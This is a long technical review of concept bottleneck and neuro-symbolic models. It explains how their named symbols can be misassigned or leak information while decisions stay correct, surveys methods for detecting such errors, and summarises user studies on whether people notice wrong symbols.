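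The best of eight models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted all twelve diagrams correctly in only 30 of 100 problems. This score understates how well it sorts individual diagrams. A model that gets 90 percent of diagrams right and makes its mistakes independently would sort all twelve correctly only 28 percent of the time.

When tested on single concepts, all eight models were at least 94 percent accurate at saying whether a shape was on the left or right of the diagram. Their accuracy at saying which way a spiral turns ranged from 44 to 64 percent, and guessing would give 50. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "clockwise" almost every time.

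Another problem was to say whether a circle was to the left or right of a notch, as seen from inside the figure. The answers mostly followed the circle's position in the whole diagram, so the symbol "left of the notch" stood for something like "on the left of the picture". Training on decisions can't have caused this misassignment, because no such training took place.

The models couldn't always recognize a concept they could name. When they had to work out the two properties themselves, OpenAI's o1 did so reliably in 44 problems. It also sorted all the diagrams correctly and proposed the right rule when asked for a list of hypotheses in only 14 of those. Twenty people who tried to work out the properties solved 47 percent of the problems on average, only slightly more than o1, and the best of them solved 68 percent. They didn't do the sorting test, so the models' results on spirals can't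 be compared with a human score.

All eight models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models handle a spiral. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, increasing model size alone, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, improved symbol recognition by 13 to 58 percent, depending on the task. Unevenness across concepts may matter more to a developer than the average, because a model that is nearly perfect on one spatial concept and performs at chance on another would still get a decent combined score.

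### Right answers from wrong symbols

Debole and colleagues then trained complete concept bottleneck models on the machine annotations. The table gives the F1 score for the decisions, then the quality of the symbols, measured by ROC-AUC against the human annotations. For the generated objects, the models decided whether the picture contained a red pill. For the faces, they predicted the person's recorded gender from 39 symbols such as hair color and glasses.

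| Source of the annotations | Generated objects | Faces | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99 / 99 | 95 / 75 | 69 / 91 |
| CLIP, with a trained extractor | 96 / 31 | 99 / 41 | 68 / 25 |
| Grounding DINO | 52 / 24 | 98 / 32 | 60 / 79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 54 / 17 | 95 / 51 | 66 / 43 |

Averages of 17 or 25 are well below the score for guessing, so they are hard to interpret as exact measures of symbol quality. The gap between machine and human annotations within each column is safer to rely on. With CLIP's annotations, the model found the red pill almost as reliably as it did with human annotations, but its symbols matched their names far less well. On the faces, all the models with machine annotations decided at least as well as the one with human annotations, though their symbols were again worse.

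Leakage explains part of this. On the faces, Debole and colleagues' leakage score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.41 with human annotations to 0.99 with annotations from LLaVA-Phi3. The length of the concept list may matter too. For birds, Debole and colleagues used the standard list of 112 concepts and got worse decisions than developers of such systems had reported with lists of up to ten thousand concepts written by language models. They suspect that a longer list lets more information through even if its concepts mean nothing.

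The second arrangement avoids this kind of leakage when the program receives only discrete answers, but its decisions can still hide wrong symbols. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to read the symbols and an exact circuit to apply the rule. The table gives results for pictures with seven objects or, for addition, two seven-digit numbers.

| Rule | Symbols right | Answers right |
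| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the two numbers | 52% | 52% |
| Exclusive-or of all digits | 49% | 60% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same color? | 62% | 92% |

The circuit makes no mistakes, so the differences come from the rules. The two figures for addition are the same because misreading a digit nearly always changes the sum. In the exclusive-or task, two misread digits cancel out. In the last task, a single mismatched pair makes the answer "no", so misreading another object often changes nothing. Someone who judged the symbols by the 92 percent would greatly overestimate their accuracy, even though no training had pushed the system towards this result.

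Human annotation still helped. After Chen and colleagues trained the model on annotated pictures with three objects, its accuracy on the symbols in seven-object pictures rose from 62 to 86 percent in the shape task and from 49 to 75 percent in the exclusive-or task. In the addition task, it rose by only one percentage point.

The exact rule also helped when the pictures contained more objects. A version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to answer the shape question directly fell from almost 100 percent accuracy with three objects to 58 percent with seven. Qwen2.5-VL combined with a circuit, without extra training, fell from 96 to 92 percent.

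### When a language model also does the reasoning

Some systems pass the symbols to a language model instead of a program. A person can still read the symbols, but can no longer derive the answer from them with certainty. Chen and colleagues compared one such system, Prism, with a circuit, using the same vision-language model for both. On the exclusive-or of three digits, about 97 percent of the symbols were right. The circuit got 97 percent of the answers right, while Prism got 51 percent, about the same as guessing.

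ViperGPT, another system in the comparison, has a language model write a program for each question, and the program calls other pretrained models to examine the picture. The programs were correct, but ViperGPT added three-digit numbers correctly only 20 percent of the time and seven-digit numbers almost never, largely because its object detector often failed to find the digits.

A developer might also ask one model for both the decision and a formal explanation. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3 VL and Llama 4 Scout. The models classified pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects after seeing one or five examples of each class. In the simplest condition, they gave only the class. In others, they added an explanation in plain language, a list of visible features, or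 if-then rules. In the most demanding condition, they had to write statements in *description logic*, a formal language for defining classes and their members.

Average accuracy fell from 93.8 percent with no explanation to 90.1 percent with description logic. Most of the drop came from Qwen3 VL, the smallest model by total size, which fell from 95.1 to 83.0 percent. The other three lost less than one point on average, so the result is weak evidence that formal explanations make decisions worse in general.

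The quality of the explanations fell more. A separate language model scored them from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of three researchers on most criteria. Lists of features scored 3.6 for covering the important things in the picture and 4.9 for logical coherence, while explanations in description logic scored 2.3 and 3.0. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced the form of the logic but left out the visual details that distinguish one class from another.

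They also saw models classify the flower correctly but output the wrong number of petals. In a system that derives the flower from the petal count, this mistake could have changed the decision. In these models, the class doesn't have to follow from the explanation, so even a correct explanation doesn't establish why the model chose that class.

### A valid proof from a wrong translation

The third arrangement has an exact reasoner, but the rules themselves now depend on a pretrained model. Suppose a traffic rule reads "The car may go only if there is no red light." The correct formula is

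go → no red light.

A language model that treats "only if" as "if" would write

no red light → go.

Suppose there is no red light and a pedestrian is on the road. The solver can prove from the second formula that the car may go, but it can't prove this from the first, which leaves room for other reasons to stop. Every step of the proof is valid, so a proof checker would accept it even though the second formula is wrong.

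There is little data on how often this happens. Stein and colleagues show one example of a related failure, in which ChatGPT wrote and ran an incorrect program to answer a question about a scene of objects. ViperGPT's programs were correct, but they dealt with three short, simple rules. Chen and colleagues gave their circuit its rules in symbolic form and left extracting such rules from English to future work. None of these studies counts valid deductions from mistranslated English or tests the leading models of late 2026.

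A computer can catch some bad translations, such as formulas with syntax errors or rules that contradict each other, but the wrong traffic rule has neither problem. A developer could have two models translate the same text and use the solver to check whether the results are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, but two models can make the same mistake. The solver can also list concrete cases that the formulas allow, such as "no red light, pedestrian on the road, car goes", and a person who knows what the rule is for can reject them without reading the formulas.

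## How can an inspector detect a misassigned symbol?

To detect a misassigned symbol, an inspector has to look at the symbols the system reports for actual pictures. Reading the cases that a rule allows can reveal a mistranslated rule, but it can't reveal a misassigned symbol because the rules look the same whatever the symbol responds to. Checks before training can show which wrong readings are possible, but not which one a particular system has learned.

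### Comparing the symbols with annotated pictures

An inspector can test the symbols most directly by having people annotate some pictures and then computing each symbol's accuracy or F1 score. This takes far fewer annotations than training does. One picture of a pedestrian without a red light is enough to expose a system that has confidently swapped the two symbols. Rare errors are harder to find. If a symbol is right in all 100 of 100 randomly chosen pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

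The choice of pictures matters too. Suppose 100 annotated pictures come from busy junctions, where pedestrians usually cross while the cars have a red light. A system with swapped symbols could then produce the following table, which researchers call a *confusion matrix*:

| In the picture | Reports neither | Reports "pedestrian" only | Reports "red light" only | Reports both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
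| neither | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a red light only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Each symbol is right in 90 of the 100 pictures and has an F1 score of 90, so the scores alone look good. The swap is visible only in the middle rows. A full matrix for 21 symbols would need about 2 million rows, so an inspector would more realistically compare each symbol with each true concept, which takes 441 small tables.

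In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues also describe *collapse*, a measure of whether a system has merged different things. If the pictures contain m combinations of true concepts and the system reports p different combinations of symbols, then

collapse = 1 − p/m.

A driving system that reports "red light" for pedestrians, for red lights and for both uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped system uses all four and scores 0, the same as a perfect system. Collapse misses every one-to-one relabeling, such as reading each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0. It can also understate merging, because a combination counts as used even if it appears only once. If the first system reports "pedestrian" by mistake in a single picture, its collapse falls to 0.25.

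Marconato and colleagues consider the need for annotations a major downside of all these measures. Detecting collapse requires them less than this suggests, because p depends only on the system's output. An inspector who knows that the pictures contain all ten digits can see, without annotations, that a system uses only two of its ten symbols.

### Comparing systems trained separately

Developers without annotations can train several systems on the same task from different random starting points and compare the symbols they assign. If the rules and data allow only one assignment, all systems that fit them perfectly must assign the same symbols. If two systems assign different digits to the same picture, at least one is wrong.

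van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 systems to say whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, are different. All 20 learned to make the right decisions, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence. An inspector who compared two of these systems at random would discover the problem only about half the time, because the other pairs share the same reading. With five systems, the chance that all of them agree drops to about 4 percent.

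Shortcuts can also cluster on particular inputs. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained systems on arithmetic with handwritten digits, using ten random starting points per task. In 94 test cases, a system misread the digits but still gave the right answer. All 94 involved multiplying by 0, where misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, all of these errors occurred in multiplications by 7 instead.

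Random misreadings would also have gone unnoticed mainly when the product was 0, but the trained systems had about 50% more such cases than chance would explain (9.4 per run, compared with 6.2). An inspector can therefore use the rule to decide where to compare systems most closely. In these tasks, a comparison limited to products other than 0 would have missed all 94 cases.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

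Training more systems helps only if they learn different readings. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore reward disagreement. Their method, BEARS, trains a group of concept extractors, or *ensemble*, one after another. Training for member number t maximizes

(fit to the decisions) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ ‖ p̄ₜ) + γ₂ · H(pₜ),

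where pₜ stands for the member's symbol probabilities and p̄ₜ for the average over all members so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the member is from that average. H is the entropy of the member's own symbols, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the two extra terms count.

Suppose the first member reports "red light" with certainty whenever it sees a pedestrian. If the second member does the same, its divergence from the average is 0. If it reports "pedestrian" instead, the average gives each reading a probability of 0.5 and the divergence rises to ln 2, or about 0.69. The car stops in either case, so the disagreement doesn't lower the first term. But if the rules and data determine a symbol's meaning, a member can disagree about it only by making wrong decisions, which lowers the first term.

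The finished system averages its members' predictions. For the pedestrian, an inspector then sees two symbols marked as uncertain instead of a wrong one marked as certain, and the decision is still "stop".

To test this, Marconato and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. They grouped predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the differences. A system that is 90 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time has a gap of 30 points. The table shows the gap for symbols in a task with the digits 0 to 4 and only four different training sums. The first figure is for familiar sums and the second for new ones.

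| System | Alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 69 / 87 | 64 / 77 | 37 / 38 |
| Semantic loss | 71 / 88 | 64 / 78 | 38 / 37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70 / 87 | 69 / 87 | 36 / 32 |

Before any correction, the gap for decisions on familiar sums was only 1 or 2 points, so an inspector could not use confidence in a decision to detect problems with its symbols. An ordinary ensemble, whose members are not rewarded specifically for disagreeing about symbols, helped very little. BEARS roughly halved the gap for symbols on familiar sums, although DeepProbLog's gap for decisions rose from 2 to 9 points.

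BEARS assigned high confidence to the digit 0 and low confidence to all the others. Marconato and colleagues say that 0 is the only digit the data determine. But according to Song and Hoehndorf, this task uses the same four sums as Takemura and colleagues' five-digit example, which also determine the 1. So the low confidence in the 1 looks like a false alarm. The entropy term may contribute, because it rewards uncertainty about any symbol.

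On the dashcam pictures of BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's gap from 84 to 58 points across all symbols, and from 75 to 14 points for the symbols that matter for driving forward or stopping.

An inspector can use this uncertainty to choose which objects to annotate, though not to determine which reading is correct. In a task with colored shapes, the researchers gave DeepProbLog ten annotated red squares and then requested annotations for the objects whose symbols were most uncertain. With BEARS, DeepProbLog identified more than 90 percent of symbols correctly after 50 requests. Without BEARS, it leveled off at about 75 percent, no better than with randomly chosen objects. Training time grows in proportion to the number of ensemble members, but five to ten were enough in these experiments.

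### Why independent symbols can't express the doubt

Detection would be simpler if a single system's probabilities showed which symbols the data leave open. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe the ideal as giving equal probability to all readings that fit the data equally well. Suppose a system must output whether two digits differ, and the pictures show a 0 and a 1. It should give 0.5 to "0 and 1" and 0.5 to "1 and 0".

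A system that treats its symbols as independent can't do this. It can only choose a probability for each digit separately. If it is undecided, each digit has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, and multiplying these gives every combination 0.25:

| Reading | Ideal probability | Independent symbols | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | "same", wrong |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | "different", right |
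| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | "different", right |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 | "same", wrong |

The right decision now has a probability of only 0.5. Training on decisions penalizes this, so the system ends up fully confident in one of the two readings. The same happens in the driving task. If a pedestrian is on the road and both symbols have a probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is active and the car is allowed to go is 0.25.

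van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, had already proved that training pushes independent symbols towards overconfidence. In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues worked out when such a system can express doubt between readings. It can do so only if the doubtful symbols make no difference to the decision once the others are fixed. For example, if "pedestrian" is certain, "red light" can stand at 0.5 because the car stops anyway. A doubt about which of the two is present doesn't meet this condition.

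Allowing symbols to depend on each other is not enough. The researchers compared several designs on the task above and on a second task, in which the decision is 0 only if both digits are 1. The second task has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately. A "joint" system gives a probability to each pair of digits, and a "sequential" system predicts the second digit after choosing the first. The researchers trained some systems on decisions in the ordinary way and others with an objective that rewards equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the decision. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

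| System | No shortcuts: digits right | With a shortcut: digits right | With a shortcut: confidence gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, ordinary training | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint, ordinary training | 69.3 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, equal probabilities | 75.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Sequential, ordinary training | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Sequential, equal probabilities | 88.8 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

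With ordinary training, the sequential system was just as overconfident as the independent one. The new objective removed most of this overconfidence but lowered accuracy from 99.9 to 88.8 percent on the task without shortcuts. A developer who uses it on every task will therefore get more wrong symbols on those without shortcuts.

### Filling in the symbols step by step

NeSyDM, which van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, introduced, gets by with one concept extractor. It is based on *masked diffusion*, a technique also used for generating text, and works as follows:

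1. All symbols start out masked, meaning that they have no value yet.
2. The network looks at the picture and at any symbols already filled in, and gives probabilities for the rest. Within this step, it treats them as independent.
3. The system draws values for some of the masked symbols at random, according to these probabilities, and repeats the second step until none are left.

In the task with a 0 and a 1, the system might fill in the first digit by drawing 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it draws a 1, the network uses that result to make the second digit a 0. Repeated runs therefore give "0 and 1" half the time, "1 and 0" the other half, and never two equal digits. To reach a decision, NeSyDM runs the procedure many times, applies the rules to each result and takes the most frequent answer. It is trained to fill in masked symbols consistently, get the decisions right and keep the symbols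 varied.

The table compares NeSyDM with DeepProbLog, the latter both alone and with BEARS. The first figure is the share of correct symbols (F1 for driving), and the second is the confidence gap. For the digits, the table shows the NeSyDM variant with the smaller gap. Some gaps are too large to reconcile easily with the accuracy beside them, so the two figures probably rely on different ways of counting symbols. It is therefore best to compare each figure across systems rather than with the figure beside it.

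| Task | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits 0 to 4, four sums | 42.8 / 69.4 | 43.3 / 36.8 | 71.2 / 4.6 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 0.4 / 81.0 | 0.5 / 28.8 | 20.3 / 2.6 |
| Real driving scenes | 10.4 / 38.9 | 19.3 / 16.0 | 18.5 / 18.9 |

NeSyDM was far better on digits, but BEARS had a slightly smaller gap on the driving scenes. Even so, NeSyDM misread four out of five digits in the second row. An inspector could tell from its low confidence not to rely on those symbols, but they remain nearly useless. NeSyDM also got almost none of the sums right for new kinds of pairs.

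The added flexibility did not hurt accuracy on a harder task without shortcuts. NeSyDM added two 15-digit numbers correctly 77 percent of the time, about as often as the best comparable systems. But developers have to balance its three training goals carefully, and the method scales well only if the rules have a compact form or the decision splits into separate parts, such as the digits of a sum.

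### Exchanging parts between models

Training a concept bottleneck model usually shapes its inference layer as well as its concept extractor, so an inspector can also compare models by swapping these parts. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several models with the same list of symbols, then connected the concept extractor of one to the inference layer of another. The swap should make little difference if "grey legs" means the same in both models, but an inference layer can't interpret a private encoding that another model has developed.

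Exchanging the inference layers of five models trained on fully annotated bird photographs made almost no difference. The models identified 70.7 percent of the birds with their own layers and 70.2 percent with exchanged ones.

The researchers also checked whether the inference layers relied only on the number of active symbols. When they supplied the true attributes, the layers identified at least 98 percent of the birds. When they shuffled which attribute went to which input, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, the same as guessing among 200 species.

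The second data set had computer-generated pictures, each of a single shape, with ten symbols and five possible decisions. Here the researchers varied λ, the weight on the annotations during joint training. The table shows percentages.

| λ | Right decisions, own inference layer | Right decisions, exchanged | Symbols that match the annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
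| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With little weight on the annotations, each model still decided almost perfectly with its own inference layer. After the models exchanged these layers, they did no better than guessing (20 percent), and their symbols matched the annotations only about half the time. Single exchanges gave widely varying results because two private codes sometimes match by chance, so an inspector needs more than two models. Training each extractor with five inference layers at once, and randomly switching off some symbols for each, raised accuracy after an exchange from 26 to 49 percent at λ = 0.1.

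A large drop shows that something is wrong, but either misassignment or leakage could be the cause. The test also cannot detect misassignment in a neuro-symbolic predictor with fixed rules. All such systems have the same inference layer, so an extractor that has swapped pedestrians and red lights performs just as well after the exchange. An inspector has to compare the symbols instead.

Average accuracy can also hide disagreement about individual pictures. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five extractors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, a similar dark species. Across all the photographs, the extractors tended to disagree most when the decision was wrong. An inspector can therefore use disagreement to find individual explanations that need checking, even if the models pass the test as a whole.

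### Why agreement doesn't prove the meaning

If separately trained systems agree, they have probably learned the same thing, but it may not match the symbol's name. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of a data set in which wings always appear against a blue background. Every extractor might then use the background to detect "wings". All of them would agree, and exchanging one for another would not reduce performance.

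Something similar may have happened with the birds. Raman and colleagues' results from covering parts of the pictures suggest that all five extractors may infer the tail color from the rest of the bird. If so, all five would pass the exchange test but get the tail color wrong on a bird with an unusual tail.

The ordinary ensembles in the BEARS experiments are further evidence. If their members had settled on different wrong digits, averaging their predictions would have lowered confidence considerably. With Logic Tensor Networks, confidence hardly changed, so the members must mostly have made the same mistakes.

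Disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement. If the symbols had fixed names during training, disagreement shows that at least one system is wrong. If a system learns its own rules, two systems may differ only in how they number their symbols, so an inspector has to match the symbols first. To uncover a mistake that all systems share, an inspector needs pictures that contain the named concept or the suspected cue but not both, such as wings in front of green leaves. Training more systems on the same data doesn't provide such pictures.

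### Showing example pictures for each symbol

It would also help if a person could see what a symbol responds to. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build this into the model with prototypes that are actual pictures, which a person can inspect. The model makes a decision in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the input into parts, such as single objects, and masks everything else.
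2. For each part, a network computes how similar it is to each prototype.
3. The part takes on the symbols that belong to the most similar prototype.
4. The inference layer derives the decision from these symbols, which are either on or off.

A table lists every prototype picture next to its symbols. One row, for example, shows a small sphere with the symbols "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal". If only two prototypes have the symbol "red", then "red" means "looks like the first picture or looks like the second". An inspector can check whether each picture in the table matches its symbols.

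Such a table would help little if the model relied on something other than the pictures. Colamonaco and colleagues therefore compute each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the representation can't contain information the picture lacks. Halfway through training, they also replace each prototype with the most similar part of a real training picture, which keeps the examples realistic.

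These restrictions had little effect on accuracy. The restricted models identified 99.2 percent of symbols correctly for colored digits, the same as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and 90.0 percent for birds, compared with the ordinary model's 89.9 percent. Accuracy fell clearly only on photographs of faces, from 81.3 to 78.5 percent.

A person can also correct errors found in the table. Models trained on digits with partly wrong annotations assigned the wrong symbol to some prototypes. Removing these prototypes raised symbol accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 percent, and correcting their symbols raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 percent. Each correction applies to every picture that matches the prototype, whereas an ordinary intervention changes only one decision.

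Looking at the examples doesn't test the matching. A person can see that a prototype shows a red traffic light, but a neural network computes how similar an input is to it, and a brake light might match too. One example also can't show which of its properties matter. A part could match the small metal sphere because of its color alone.

A match doesn't require a minimum similarity, either. The similarities become probabilities that always add up to 1, so a mailbox in a street scene has to match some prototype, possibly the one for pedestrians, even if it resembles none of them.

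The table also omits the segmentation step. If the segmentation network misses a pedestrian, no prototype can correct the error. For the birds, the researchers skipped segmentation and compared whole photographs, so the model could still infer a tail color from the bird's head.

More prototypes make the model more accurate but give people more to check. Someone who has checked them all would still have to test borderline pictures, such as brake lights at dusk, to see which prototypes they match.

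## Do people notice when the symbols are wrong?

Most people who use a system with named symbols see one input, its symbols and a decision. They won't train a second one or annotate a hundred pictures to test the system, so they can only compare the symbols with what they see in the input. Whether this works depends on the kind of fault.

A person can spot a *visible error* by looking at the input, such as when a system reports a striped chest but the bird in the photograph has a plain one. With a *systematic misassignment*, such as the swap of "pedestrian" and "red light", the reported values may look right on most inputs because the two usually appear together. The person can notice the fault only on inputs where just one of them appears, and can't notice it at all if they can't judge the input, like a patient who reads "bone spur" next to their own x-ray.

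### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 participants, who made 6,959 decisions. In one experiment, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people each sorted ten photographs of birds into two species, Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow. The concept bottleneck models had six symbols per task, three pointing to each answer. The symbols included "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails, and "white throat" and "striped chest" for the birds.

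Each participant was in one of four groups. The first had no support, the second saw only the system's decision, and the third also saw the six symbols as boxes, blue for "detected" and gray for "not detected". The fourth could also click a box to switch the symbol and see whether the decision changed. The system was wrong about two of the ten items. Participants received no feedback, but the instructions warned the three supported groups that the system could make mistakes. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

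| Items | No support | Decision only | Symbols shown | Symbols editable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| All sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Sparrows, system right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

All three kinds of support helped with the emails, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Only the two groups that saw symbols did significantly better on the sparrows than people without support. The researchers excluded many inattentive participants from the sparrow study, most of them from the group without support. Those who remained in that group were probably more careful than average, so the table may understate the benefit of support.

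When the system misjudged an email, people who saw the symbols were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the decision. This is the best evidence in the two studies that symbols help people resist a wrong decision, but it is barely statistically significant. The group with editable symbols saw the same boxes, but its advantage over the decision-only group was smaller and not significant. People who saw the symbols also did about as well on these emails as people with no support, so the symbols seem to have undone the harm from bad advice more than they helped people find mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

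The sparrow study showed no such benefit. Its averages imply that on birds the AI misclassified, people without AI support were right about 70 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's decision, alone or with symbols they couldn't edit, were right 50 to 55 percent of the time, and those who could edit the symbols were right 60 percent of the time. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

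### When people changed a symbol

Participants who could edit the symbols provide more direct evidence of whether people notice wrong symbols, because they were asked to correct the symbols even if they agreed with the decision.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong symbols that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right symbols that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Right answers on items where they changed a symbol | 82% | 88% |
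| Right answers on other items | 83% | 79% |

People changed wrong symbols more often than right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But they left two thirds of the wrong sparrow symbols unchanged, even though Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird. More than a third of participants never changed a symbol. The rest changed roughly half of the wrong sparrow symbols and a third of the wrong email symbols. These rates probably understate how much people noticed, because some may have seen an error and not bothered to click.

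Excluding participants who never changed a symbol raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for people who saw only the decision. But people who choose to change symbols may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion produced no comparable gain for the emails. This only partly answers the objection, because extra effort may help more when the task is unfamiliar.

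The boxes also didn't show the strength of each symbol, which the system used to make its decisions. Participants saw only blue or gray, and the instructions explained that the same boxes could lead to different decisions. As with leakage, part of the decision depended on information that the person reading the symbols didn't have.

### Rejecting a correct decision

A person who notices a wrong symbol still has to decide what to do about it. In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of only the birds that the system had classified correctly. Among people who could see the symbols but not edit them, each additional wrong symbol multiplied the odds of following the correct decision by 0.72. If 90 percent would follow it when all the symbols are right, about 87 percent would with one wrong symbol and 82 percent with two. People who could edit the symbols showed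 no such decline.

The result is suggestive at best, because the difference between the two groups was barely significant and the decline among people who couldn't edit was not significant by itself. No picture had more than two wrong symbols, which also made an effect hard to measure.

If the effect is real, some people notice wrong symbols and rely on the system less. Relying on it less is sensible when wrong symbols signal a wrong decision, but it can be dangerous with a reasoning shortcut, as in the earlier example of the passenger who switches off "red light" while a pedestrian is in front of the car.

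The questionnaires show only a slight loss of trust. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the supported groups in either study. But participants who were shown edited symbols were less convinced than the decision-only group that the system could outperform a human novice.

### When people disagree about a name

To count the wrong symbols, two of the researchers independently marked which of the six concepts each item contained, using the definitions participants had read. They initially agreed on 90 percent of the judgments for the birds and 74 percent for the emails. They disagreed on about 47 of the 180 email judgments (six for each of 30 emails). Bogani and colleagues left the email judgments out of the analysis because they considered them too unreliable.

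The disagreement is understandable because the definitions are broad. An email has an "operational tone" if its style is informational, procedural, technical or organizational, which could describe either a real reminder about an unpaid invoice or a fake one. If two researchers can't agree on whether the name fits, a participant who sees an unexpected blue box can't easily tell whether the symbol is wrong or the term is being used more broadly. So people may explain away a misassigned symbol when its name is vague.

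Clear names can also mislead. Bogani and colleagues reworded some annotations to make them easier for participants to understand. Participants saw "crested head" where the original annotation was "brown crown", which describes a color, not a tuft of feathers. The network also learned "warm-colored eyebrow" from annotations about the nape, the back of the neck. The study did not measure whether anyone noticed these small mismatches.

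People also disagree about what makes a good explanation. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two explanations for the same image, from different concept bottleneck models, was more useful. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. All three agreed on only 31 percent of pairs, and 12 percent had no majority.

### Experts and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied both specialists and lay people. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either malignant melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The system used 22 symbols, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed 70 percent of these images correctly. All twelve participants could change the symbols with sliders, and seven did.

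The specialists agreed with the system's original diagnosis on 66 percent of the images where they changed a symbol and 82 percent of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing symbols brought the specialists' trust closer to the system's true accuracy. But the specialists may have changed symbols mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. Specialists who changed symbols diagnosed 78.6 percent of images correctly, almost the same as the 78.0 percent for those who didn't.

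The lay study had 104 participants, who each played 15 games of blackjack, all but the first with advice from a system. The system's symbols described the cards, such as the sum of the player's hand. Half of the participants used an accurate system, which chose the best move 99 percent of the time in tests. The others used one that was right 81 percent of the time, because Furby and colleagues had trained it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. Players could see the cards, so they could check whether the symbols were correct.

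The table shows how often players made the best move, in percent. It omits the groups that also saw maps of the image regions behind each symbol.

| System | Decision only | Symbols shown | Editable, player made no changes | Editable, player made changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 84.6 | 91.0 | 86.6 | 83.8 |
| Inaccurate | 78.1 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 84.3 |

Seeing the symbols helped players significantly, but changing them did not. Each group had only 13 players, and the last two columns split a group further, so the individual figures are rough. Players did react to visible errors. They made fewer changes as the games went on when the symbols were right, but kept making about two per move when the symbols were wrong. Furby and colleagues don't report whether anyone realized that aces and sevens were the problem.

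Correcting the symbols also didn't reliably improve the system's own decisions. The specialists' changes brought the symbols closer to the annotations or left them equally accurate, but the system's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues suspect that the system and the specialists relied on different concepts. In the blackjack study, only the inaccurate system benefited from changes.

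Players also agreed with the system more often when they changed a symbol, on 87 percent of those moves compared with 77 percent of the others. This may not mean they trusted it more, because the count includes agreement with any decision the system displayed before or after a change, which gave players more chances to agree. If we count only agreement with the original decision, the two figures are practically the same.

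### How many symbols can a person check?

A person has to recognize whether a concept is in the picture to notice that its symbol is wrong. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 people, who marked which concepts from a list they saw in photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group saw example images instead.

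| Concepts on the list | Share of present concepts that people recognized | Median time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 72% | 17 seconds |
| 16 | 61% | 28 seconds |
| 32 | 57% | 46 seconds |

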